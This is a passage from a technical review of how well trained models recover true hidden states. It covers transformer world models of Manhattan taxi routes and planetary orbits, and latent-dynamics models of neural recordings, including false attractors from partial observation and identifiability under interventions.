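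| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression failure means the taxi's past route affects the model's predictions when it shouldn't. This resembles an invented feature, except that it affects the output. Low distinction recall means the model treats different states alike, as it would if information were missing. The random-walk model distinguished states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

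The compression score is strict, because a pair of routes scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test samples 30 continuations of 40 moves each, or 1,200 moves. If acceptance differed between the two routes on one move in 1,700, independently, the pair would score 0 about half the time. Even probabilities of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other count as a difference, because they fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as too sensitive and tests models with adversarial sequences instead.

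### The reconstructed map and detours

The researchers mapped the random-walk model's errors by generating routes for 6,400 origin-destination pairs and building a map on which those routes would be possible. They kept the true intersections and added false streets only when a route required them. The map contained streets whose directions didn't match their labels and streets that would have to pass over others.

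A few errors could have produced this tangled map, so the researchers also built a map from correct routes corrupted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan's real streets. But this control places errors at random, so it doesn't rule out that the model has a correct internal map and makes errors that cluster in particular situations.

In a more practical test, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with detours, which were random legal moves that still left a route to the destination. With detours on 1% of moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with detours on half of the moves, and 74% with detours on three quarters. The 74% dropped to 51% when each detour was instead the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

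Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression metric. This result is dated, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

### A faithful map inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. Using these directions, they decoded 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

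They then tested whether the model uses this information. In each trial, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the one for another intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different move. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that was correct for the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the researchers used random intersections. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the decoded state changed the output in the expected way.

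The researchers also tested the transition rule by inserting an intersection's direction, giving the model a move, and checking which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The rule is therefore mostly right, but clearly less accurate than the decoding of the current position.

A model with such a map can still make illegal moves because it squeezes the directions for more than 4,500 intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may then choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which are rare in the training data.

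Beckmann and colleagues dispute what the compression test measures. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The model had the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers moved the destination further away, the continuations became longer but the initial routes stayed the same, and the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the wrong intersection where the routes meet.

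I find this convincing for the random-walk model, but it doesn't make the failures harmless. Continuously strengthening the signal for the correct position in the edited layer raised compression only from 0.524 to 0.691, so the weakness of that signal explains only part of the problem. The model still doesn't meet Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, which requires it to accept every legal sequence and reject every illegal one.

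Results were worse for the models trained on shortest paths. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% to 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, although the 2024 probes were right more than 90% of the time. The two studies used different methods, and the 2024 figure is an average over test examples, which gives busy intersections more weight.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied the compression idea to neurons in transformers that write out intermediate steps. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it divided the number of neurons active on both by the number active on at least one. It concluded that these transformers recover the underlying states.

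### Training the transition rule directly

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reused the random-walk data but trained for six passes instead of one. The standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with random detours on three quarters of the moves. The 2024 scores of 0.50 and 74% may therefore be lower partly because that model had not finished training.

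They also tested a new objective, NextLat, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. This encourages the states to follow a consistent rule. NextLat raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes with detours to 95%. The effective rank of the states, the measure used earlier for readout matrices, fell from 160 to 53.

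Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and the state predictions are perfect, the state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. The state could still contain surplus information, since a complete record of the past would also satisfy the theorem. The evidence that NextLat removes surplus information comes from the experiments.

Greater robustness to detours doesn't always come with better compression. Another training method in the comparison, JTP, scored only 0.32 on compression but slightly outperformed the standard transformer on detours, at 87%. Training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead raised the detour score to 95% but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), by contrast, found that predicting several tokens improved compression too.

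### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and predicted the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on held-out solar systems. In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the planets' relative positions and velocities and the masses.

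The researchers wanted to know whether the model would use this state when it learned something new. Their inductive-bias probe has four steps:

1. Create a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the true state. If there are finitely many states, each one can get a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, meaning continue its training on the new task.
3. Record the copy's predictions for inputs outside the dataset.
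4. Repeat with many datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If the model generalizes by state, each copy should make the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, whatever the labels. R-IB measures this. The copies should not consistently make the same prediction for two inputs in different states, which D-IB measures. Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative model.

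For example, a token might move an agent left or right along a line of five positions, or leave it in place. Starting from position 1, "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, so a model should always make the same prediction for both. A transformer trained on such sequences scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its top predictions were always legal moves. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

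Because orbital states are continuous, the researchers used outputs that were linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

A linear probe shows that some set of weights can extract the state from fixed activations. The inductive-bias probe shows whether fine-tuning uses the state, which is closer to what a scientist would want from the model. But its result also depends on the fine-tuning. On the board game Othello, a transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 for the pretrained one.

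Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal moves with similar directions. But that model also distinguished the individual intersections, so a bias toward legal moves does not prove that the full state is missing.

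### The force law after fine-tuning

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on the true force vectors at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarize its predictions. In five samples they got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample.

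Symbolic regression returns a formula even for inaccurate predictions, so these formulas shouldn't be taken as laws stored in the network. The important result is that the transformer failed the test that the oracle passed.

A typical planet in the data has about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass, and a planet that light follows almost the same orbit whatever its exact mass. One could therefore object that the model had no way to learn the planet's mass, m₂, from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including the force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motions, but the recovered formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong. The test on our solar system avoids the problem because they scaled each planet's largest force to 1, which cancels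 its mass.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random embedding, a list of numbers, so the transformer has to learn which bins are neighbors. In the released orbit model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. The model's near-perfect predictions imply that it still distinguishes nearby positions, so the information is probably there in a form that a linear probe can't fully recover.

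Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on single planets, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to make long predictions stable. They varied how many past positions the model could see:

| Past positions available | Probe R² for force | Probe R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with two positions is called Newtonian because it seems to compute forces, and the one with 100 is called Keplerian after Kepler, who showed that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately, so a researcher who wanted Newton's law and chose by prediction error would have picked the wrong model.

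The force result is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

In these simulations, force equals acceleration, so its components are roughly linear combinations of the model's two input positions and its output. Any model that predicts well from two positions therefore has to contain something close to these components. The probe doesn't show that the model would use the force on a new task.

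The Keplerian model may also have the right state. If the strength of the star's pull is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. The two descriptions therefore represent the same state, but they are related nonlinearly, which an affine score such as State R² would penalize. In practice, the models would behave differently if something knocked the planet onto a new orbit. A model that computes the force from the last two positions could predict correctly almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using points from the old orbit.

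## Brain recordings: spurious attractors and model choice without a known truth

In most tests so far, a simulation or a street map provided the true hidden state. Nobody knows the true state of a brain, so State R² can't be computed for a model of a brain recording. Researchers usually fit many models and interpret the one that best predicts held-out data. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested this practice on a model whose dynamics can be read from a single curve.

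### An energy landscape fitted to spikes

Their latent state is one number, x, which moves like a ball rolling over hills and valleys while random kicks push it around:

dx/dt = −DΦ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

Φ(x) is the height of the landscape, Φ′(x) is its slope, ξ(t) is random noise, and D sets the strength of the noise. The valley bottoms are the attractors. The state also sets the neuron's firing rate, and the spikes are Poisson, as before. Over a long run, the time spent near x is proportional to exp(−Φ(x)). If a hill 2 units high separates two valleys, the state is at the top e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as often as at the bottom of either valley.

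One of their simulated tests used such a landscape, and *Example 2* in the neuralflow software package reproduces it. The valleys lie at x = −0.6 and x = 0.6, where the neuron fires at 40 and 160 spikes per second. Each of the two data samples contains about 20,000 spikes, or roughly 200 seconds of activity, and is split evenly between training and validation.

Each of the 50,000 training steps changes the landscape slightly, so a single fit produces a long series of candidate models. Genkin and Engel found that the true shape appeared first and that spurious hills and valleys developed later. Held-out likelihood rose quickly at first, then stayed almost flat while these spurious features grew. The overfitted models also generated spike trains whose basic statistics were nearly indistinguishable from the true ones. When the researchers drew fresh spikes at every training step, the fit reliably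 recovered the true landscape, so the spurious features came mainly from noise in a limited sample.

The model with the best held-out score was the right one for some simulated datasets, but for others it had spurious features, because the validation spikes are noisy too. As a rough illustration, suppose two models differ only in a region that the state visits for 2 seconds of the validation data. The true rate there is 100 spikes per second, and the wrong model predicts 105. The right model's expected advantage in log-likelihood is only 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the wrong model scores higher more than a third of the time. Genkin and Engel report that common forms of regularization did not solve the problem.

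### Features that two samples share

Noise differs between two samples of the same activity, but the true features are the same. Genkin and Engel therefore choose a model by agreement instead of likelihood:

1. Split the recording in two and fit a landscape to each part, saving the models along the way.
2. Give each saved model a complexity score, the negative entropy of its latent trajectories. A flat landscape scores low because the state can wander freely, and more structure raises the score.
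3. Compare models of the same complexity from the two parts.
4. Keep the most complex model reached before the two series start to diverge.

The two fits need to be matched by complexity because the second valley may appear much earlier in training in one than in the other. If you compared them at the same training step, they could differ on a real feature.

The current version of neuralflow measures disagreement as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions of x, and sets the threshold at 0.002. Suppose x spends half its time in each of two valleys under one model. If the split is 55 to 45 under the other model, the divergence is about 0.00125 (using natural logarithms), which passes. A 60 to 40 split gives about 0.005, which doesn't. A looser threshold of 0.008 selects landscapes that visibly disagree.

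In simulations with several different true landscapes, this method picked models close to the truth. The researchers then applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys performing a fixation task. Neurons there switch irregularly between vigorous and faint firing. Earlier models with either abrupt jumps between two states or smooth fluctuations could divide the recording into "On" and "Off" periods, so fitting them did not show whether the circuit has one attractor or several. The models with the best held-out likelihood differed between parts of the data, while those chosen by agreement were consistent. Their landscapes had two valleys, which favors jumps between two fairly stable states.

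The researchers fitted each recording channel separately, and the landscapes also agreed across channels. This supports a state shared by the local network, but it isn't an independent replication, because the channels recorded the same fluctuations at the same time. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* later used the same kind of selection on its recordings. Its model separates a decision variable from the neurons' tuning to that variable.

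### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement between samples removes errors that vary with the noise. It can't remove an error that every fit makes for the same reason.

Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, give a clear example, although they were testing something else. They simulated 200 trials of a decision in which the state drifts down a straight slope and the trial ends when it reaches a boundary. Their full method recovered the slope. When they left out the rule that each trial must end at a boundary, the fitted landscape developed a large barrier near one boundary, because a barrier keeps the state inside and the simplified likelihood was higher for paths that had not yet left. Under that likelihood, the landscape with the false barrier scored higher than the true one.

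Splitting these trials in two would not help, since both halves would favor the barrier. More data would make things worse in one respect, because the fits to the two halves would agree more closely and look more trustworthy.

A similar caution applies to models of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. Zang and colleagues found that extra current terms made their fitted decoders more alike, but they did not take this as evidence that the models had recovered the dynamics.

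### Recording only some of the neurons

Electrodes record only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons, which is a more troubling source of shared bias. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated a "teacher" network, recorded some of its neurons, and trained a "student" model to reproduce their activity.

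They began with two teachers that both keep a running total of an input. The first is a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity sustains itself, so the state stays wherever the input has pushed it along a line. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and then fades, so the memory lasts only while the signal is traveling down the chain.

Qian and colleagues recorded 25 of each teacher's 500 neurons and fitted a student, a linear model with five latent variables, to each recording. Both students reproduced the recorded activity very well. To test for a line attractor, Qian and colleagues used a score from Nair and colleagues, who in 2023 reported an approximate line attractor for aggression in the hypothalamus. The score is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's two longest time constants, and Nair and colleagues treated values above 1 as a sign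 of an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest activity pattern took more than 64 times as long to fade as the next slowest. The chain teacher has no such slow pattern, because all its time constants are the same.

### The two-neuron case

The error already appears in a chain of two neurons driven by noise:

τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂ + noise

τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + noise

Neuron 2 drives neuron 1, and each forgets its own activity with time constant τ. An experimenter records only neuron 1 and fits a student with one unknown, the strength a with which the neuron excites itself:

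τ dx/dt = −x + ax + noise

Qian and colleagues derive the best-fitting student for a long recording. Here their formula reduces to the covariance of z₁ and z₂ divided by the variance of z₁. If we scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has variance 1, z₂ has variance 1, the covariance is 0.5, and z₁ has variance 1.5. So a = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and the student's time constant is τ/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5τ instead of τ, because the fit represents the drive from the unrecorded neuron as self-excitation.

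If the experimenter records only the last neuron of a longer chain, a is always 1 − 1/V, where V is that neuron's variance, and the time constant is Vτ:

| Neurons in the chain | Variance of the last neuron | Student's self-excitation a | Student's time constant | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.5τ | τ |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 3.5τ | τ |
| 100 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 11.3τ | τ |
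| 1,000 | 35.7 | 0.97 | 35.7τ | τ |

At a = 1 the student's activity would never decay, making it a perfect attractor. Qian and colleagues prove that the student approaches this limit when the experimenter records any fixed number of neurons from the end of the chain. As the chain gets longer, one of the student's eigenvalues approaches 1 and the rest approach 0.

Even if we knew the ground truth, we could not tell from State R² that this student is wrong. Its latent state is an exact copy of z₁, so State R² is 1. The student and the recorded neuron are also both Gaussian with the same variance, so their long-run distributions are identical. Their timing differs slightly. In the two-neuron case, the correlation between activity at one moment and activity a time τ later is 0.49 for the teacher and 0.51 for the student.

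This model treats something that came from outside the recorded neurons as if those neurons had produced it. The flip-flop model had the opposite error, because it used inferred inputs to hold a memory that the circuit held itself.

### When a slow mode can be trusted

Partial recording doesn't always create false attractors. Suppose instead that the two neurons excite each other with strength 0.5, so the circuit's longest time constant is 2τ. A student fitted to only one neuron has a = 0.25 and a time constant of 1.33τ, which is too short. Qian and colleagues prove that when connections are symmetric, as here, the student never overestimates the longest time constant, and that it recovers a nearly perfect line attractor even from a small share of the neurons. A fitted model therefore tends to show a line attractor that exists in the circuit, but it may also show one that doesn't.

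Their formula also suggests refitting the model to subsets of the recorded neurons as a check. With symmetric connections and unlimited data, recording more neurons can only raise the estimate of the longest time constant or leave it unchanged, so an estimate that fell as neurons were added would count against a symmetric attractor. In the mutual pair, the estimate rises from 1.33τ with one neuron to 2τ with both. In a chain of three, it falls from 1.88τ with one neuron to 1.24τ with two and τ with all three. A fall would be harder to detect when even the full recording covers a tiny share of the circuit. Real connections are also not symmetric, so a rising estimate would be only weak evidence of an attractor.

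Sampling few neurons also causes ordinary sampling error. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) analyzes an idealized case in which the researcher already knows the system's equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the latent state. Reconstructions are right on average, but any one can be far off when the sample of neurons is very sparse. Comparing different sets of neurons could reveal this error because it would vary between sets, whereas the chain's false attractor is a bias that similar sets would all show.

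### Wrong attractors from several fitting methods

Qian and colleagues found the same kind of error in networks with low-rank connections, a popular model of the cortex in which a few patterns of connectivity shape all the activity. When only 5% of the teacher's neurons were observed, a student trained on a linear teacher with two such patterns learned a false line attractor, and a student trained on a teacher with three learned a false plane attractor.

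Linear students can't have an eigenvalue above 1 in this setting, because their activity would grow without limit. Nonlinear students can, because their units saturate, and some of them settled into repeating loops that the teacher lacked. Four common methods for fitting nonlinear students all produced the wrong attractors, so different methods can agree and still be wrong. Adding hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not fix the problem.

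Many researchers make this worse by choosing the smallest latent space that explains most of the variance, which for these two integrators would have at most two dimensions. A long feedforward chain can't fit into two dimensions, so a model that small can produce a long memory only through a slow eigenvalue. Too many latent dimensions caused problems in the simulated flip-flop, but a model with too few can also get the mechanism wrong.

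### Predicting new neurons from few trials

Dabholkar and Barak's few-shot co-smoothing addresses a separate problem, superfluous latent activity. Ordinary co-smoothing doesn't penalize this activity because its readout learns from all the training trials, which is enough data to learn to ignore an extra dimension or to give an extra state the same output as the state it duplicates. The few-shot readout learns from only k trials, so each unnecessary quantity it has to estimate makes it less accurate.

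This penalty shrinks quickly as k grows, as in the earlier example of a neuron with the same chance p of spiking at two time steps. An estimate of p from m observations has variance p(1 − p)/m, and the expected loss in log-likelihood per prediction is about that variance divided by 2p(1 − p), or 1/(2m). Over the two steps, the total loss is about 1/(2k) for the good model, which pools the observations from both steps, and 1/k for the bad one. With k = 6, these losses are 0.083 and 0.167, but with k = 128 they are only 0.004 and 0.008.

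In a linear regression example with continuous latent states, Dabholkar and Barak show that unnecessary dimensions again raise the error when k is small, but here the effect disappears completely above a critical number of trials.

To test the score on the monkey maze recordings, they needed a substitute for the true state. They trained many LFADS models and many STNDT models (a type of transformer), and kept those with high co-smoothing. They then used linear regression to predict each model's latent states from every other model's, which they call cross-decoding. They reasoned that every good predictor must contain the true state but may also add something of its own, so the model whose latent states are best predicted from the others' should have the fewest additions.

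Suppose one model has the latent state z, a second has (z, w₁) and a third has (z, w₂), where z has variance 1 and the invented w₁ and w₂ are unrelated with variance 0.25 each. If we predict each model's latent state from those of the other two, we explain all of the variance in the first but leave 20% unexplained in the second and in the third. This is the same regression as State R², with the other models' latent states in place of the true state.

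On the maze data, models with high few-shot scores (k = 128) tended to be easy for the other models to predict. Ordinary co-smoothing scores showed no such relationship. Two LFADS models with nearly identical co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643, differed clearly on cross-decoding.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. If every model learned the same spurious w, cross-decoding would treat it as real. A model that lacks a true variable is also easy to predict from the others, so the comparison should include only models with high co-smoothing. The test covered one dataset, and the researchers chose k and the readout's weight penalty so that the few-shot scores would separate the models. Anyone using the score on other data would have to choose them again. In the simulations with hidden Markov models, cross-decoding tracked the truth even better than few-shot co-smoothing, but it requires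 training a population of models.

### Which check catches which error

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood or co-smoothing | Underfitting | Invented activity, wrong dynamics |
| Agreement between data samples | Features fitted to noise | Errors from shared assumptions or unrecorded neurons |
| Cross-decoding | Invented activity that differs between models | Missing variables, invented activity that all the models share |
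| Cycle-consistency | Latent activity that barely affects the predicted rates | Invented activity that the readout uses |
| Few-shot co-smoothing | Latent activity that makes a new readout harder to learn | Wrong dynamics in a compact latent state |
| Long-run statistics | Missing attractors, wrong timescales, false oscillations | Latent activity that doesn't affect the output, different mechanisms with similar statistics |

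The checks are complementary. Cycle-consistency detected the spurious activity in the 32-dimensional flip-flop model, but it missed the wrong dynamics of the LFADS model that relied on inferred inputs to maintain its memories. Running that model for a long time without those inputs would have revealed the error.

The student of the two-neuron chain would pass nearly every check in the table. Cycle-consistency and few-shot prediction would not flag it, because it has no superfluous latent activity. Fits to two long recordings would give the same a. Of the long-run statistics, only those that measure timing could distinguish it from the teacher, and the difference is small. All the checks use the same passive recording of the same neurons, so they can't recover information that the recording lacks. Qian and colleagues regard directly perturbing the neurons as the obvious way to settle such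 a case.

Agreement between models is more informative when they are built on different assumptions, because they are less likely to share a bias. For example, agreement between a GRU and a neural ODE is better evidence than agreement between two GRUs. Still, the four fitting methods in the nonlinear test differed considerably, and all of them got the attractors wrong.

### Current practice

Recent work does not apply these checks consistently. In *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the field's main goal as reverse-engineering the hidden rules by which the brain processes information. Yet they also write that the Neural Data Transformer, which is faster than LFADS and has no recurrence, demonstrates that explicit recurrence isn't strictly necessary for recovering neural dynamics. Neither speed nor accurate prediction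 can demonstrate that. The transformer placed second in the 2021 benchmark even though it has no learned dynamics to compare with the circuit's.

The survey puts models that use behavior in a separate group, where a latent representation counts as valid if it matches what the animal does. Behavior is useful evidence because it is measured separately from the neural recording. *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex* found that more complex models predicted held-out neural activity better than simpler ones but did not explain behavior better. Some of the complex models also switched between sets of dynamics at moments that were hard to explain, possibly because of overfitting. However, predicting behavior accurately from the latent state doesn't rule out spurious features in it, because the decoder, like any probe, can ignore them.

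In their October 2026 toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues cite two ways to limit invented features when the true system is unknown. One is Genkin and Engel's search for agreement at minimum complexity, and the other is an injective readout like ODIN's. The first addresses noise and the second addresses hidden latent activity, so neither would correct the chain's false attractor.

Anatomical data can help with that error. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed this connection and explained the second population's activity by false recurrent dynamics, much as the student did with the chain. A second model, given a map of which neurons in the two populations connect but not how strongly, recovered the sign and pattern of the connection strengths.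 When the researchers pushed both models into a saturated state and let them relax, the unconstrained model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate, while the constrained one closely followed the simulated brain.

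## Using interventions to narrow down the hidden system

A simple experiment can reveal the false attractor in the two-neuron chain, which passes nearly every check on a passive recording. The experimenter gives the recorded neuron a small extra push on many trials and compares its average activity with trials that had no push. In the true chain, 37% of the push remains after one time constant τ, while the fitted student predicts 51%. Passive data distinguish the student from the true chain far less clearly, because their correlations over the same interval differ by only 0.02. For the chain of 1,000 neurons, the student predicts that 97% of the push remains, while the true figure is still 37%.

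For a given kind of data, an identifiability theorem specifies how the latent states of two models must be related if both models give the observations exactly the same probability distribution. An alignment score should ignore exactly the differences that the theorem allows. A stricter score penalizes a model for choices that the data could not determine, while a looser one misses errors that the data could have revealed. State R² fits an affine map, so it suits data that determine the latent state up to an affine map.

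### When an affine map is all that remains

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Here f gives the next state instead of the rate of change:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + noise

noiseless observation = g(zₜ)

Suppose two models produce the same distribution of observations, and both meet these conditions:

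- The readout g is injective and smooth, and so is its inverse.
- The latent noise is Gaussian, reaches every direction, and has the same covariance at every state.
- The dynamics f are smooth, and at one state or more their Jacobian is invertible, so a small displacement in any direction still affects the next state.
- The measurement noise does not hide differences between distributions of noiseless observations. Poisson and Gaussian noise both qualify.

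Then ẑₜ = Mzₜ + c at every time step, for one invertible matrix M and one constant c.

The proof is short with a single latent variable. Let ẑ = ψ(z), and write z′ for the state after z. The log probability of z′ given z is −(z′ − f(z))²/(2q) plus a constant, where q is the noise variance. Differentiating once by z′ and once by z gives f′(z)/q, which does not contain z′. The same steps for the second model give

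ψ′(z′) × f̂′(ψ(z)) × ψ′(z)/q̂

The two results must be equal, so ψ′(z′) cannot vary with z′, and ψ is a straight line.

Because the noise has the same size in every state, it can show where a relabeling stretches the state more in some places than in others. For example, the relabeling ẑ = z + z³ has slope 1 + 3z², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in z becomes noise of about 0.1 in ẑ when z = 0, but about 1.3 when z = 2. The relabeled model would need noise that changes with the state, which the second condition forbids.

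The condition on f is also necessary. If f sent every state to the same point, successive states would be independent draws from one Gaussian. With two latent variables and equal noise in both, you could then rotate each state around the center by an angle that grows with its distance from the center. The states would keep the same distribution, but no affine map could recover the original states from the rotated ones.

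The theorem is strong largely because it assumes an injective readout. This assumption rules out the invented coordinate w, which doesn't affect the readout, and every other kind of hidden latent activity.

### Clamping one of two variables

The affine theorem requires no intervention. Interventions reduce the ambiguity further, as Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, showed for linear dynamics and a piecewise-linear readout. Tolle and colleagues extend their model to nonlinear dynamics:

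zₜ₊₁ = m ⊙ f(zₜ) + Buₜ + noise

Here u is the known stimulation, and the learned matrix B specifies which latent variables each stimulation channel drives. The mask m is 0 for driven variables and 1 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A driven variable therefore takes its value from the stimulation plus noise, regardless of its past, which makes the stimulation a hard intervention, or clamp.

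Let D be the diagonal matrix with the true system's mask on its diagonal, and D̂ the same for the model. If both produce the same data with and without stimulation, then MD = D̂M. For a single entry of M, this says

(mⱼ − m̂ᵢ)Mᵢⱼ = 0

If a channel drives either true variable j or model variable i but not both, then Mᵢⱼ = 0 and model variable i contains none of true variable j.

The linear system from the first section shows why. Its variables shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 at each step, and its indistinguishable copy uses the coordinates w = (z₁ + z₂, z₂). Now clamp z₁ at 2, ignoring noise:

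| State before the clamp | True state one step later | Copy's state one step later |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

In the true system, the first variable is 2 regardless of what came before. Neither of the copy's variables is constant, but in the model, stimulation can affect a variable only by removing its dependence on what came before. The copy therefore cannot reproduce the data.

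Mixing the variables the other way, as w = (z₁, z₁ + z₂), fails for a different reason. From z = (1, 1), the clamp sets w₁ to 2, as it should, but w₂ becomes 2.5, whereas its undisturbed rule gives 1.4. The stimulation has changed w₂ while leaving it dependent on its past, which the model does not allow either. The only changes still allowed are swapping the two variables and rescaling and shifting each one separately.

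With more variables, the same conclusion holds if, for every pair, some intervention channel clamps exactly one of the two. If every channel clamps both variables in a pair or neither, the two can stay mixed. One channel per variable is more than enough, because each variable only needs to be clamped by a different combination of channels. Each channel either clamps a variable or doesn't, so four channels give 16 combinations, which is enough in principle to separate 12 variables.

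A model that separates the variables can predict the effect of stimulating a combination of them that never occurred in training.

### Ambiguous data and a model class that excludes the truth

Tolle and colleagues distinguish two reasons a fitted model can have the wrong dynamics. The data may be consistent with several systems, a problem that interventions can remedy. The model class may also exclude the true system, as the class of linear models did on the flip-flop task, and then only a more flexible model can help.

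They tested this on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified neuron with a fast, voltage-like variable v and a slow recovery variable w:

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + 0.5

12.5 dw/dt = v + 0.7 − 0.8w

With these values, the state settles into a repeating loop. A linear model can't represent a loop that nearby trajectories return to, because doubling any trajectory's distance from the model's fixed point gives another valid trajectory.

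The researchers mapped the two latent variables to four observations and simulated 200 training trials of 50 seconds, with about one pulse every five seconds. They trained linear and nonlinear models from ten random starts each, then tested them on 100 new trajectories with somewhat stronger pulses. The nonlinear models recovered the loop, and their latent accuracy, explained below, averaged 0.97. The linear models identified which channel drove which variable but learned a spiral instead of the loop. Model selection across one to four latent dimensions gave the correct number, two.

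During training, the researchers set small entries of B to zero, because even a tiny entry would count as a clamp. Without this step, latent accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.74, even though the interventions were the same. Informative data therefore do not guarantee recovery if training finds the wrong pattern of targets.

### Open-loop rollout and latent accuracy

Tolle and colleagues report three correlations on held-out trials:

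1. **Reconstruction accuracy.** The encoder reads the whole trial, and the readout reproduces the observations.
2. **Rollout accuracy.** The encoder supplies only the initial state. The learned dynamics then generate the rest of the trial from the known stimulation, with no further observations. This is an open-loop rollout.
3. **Latent accuracy.** The rollout is the same, but the comparison is with the true latent trajectory, after matching the variables one to one and fitting a scale and a shift for each.

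Latent accuracy uses stricter matching than State R² and, unlike State R², scores states that the learned dynamics had to generate. A model that holds a memory only because its controller keeps receiving the spikes could have a high State R², but it would fail a rollout.

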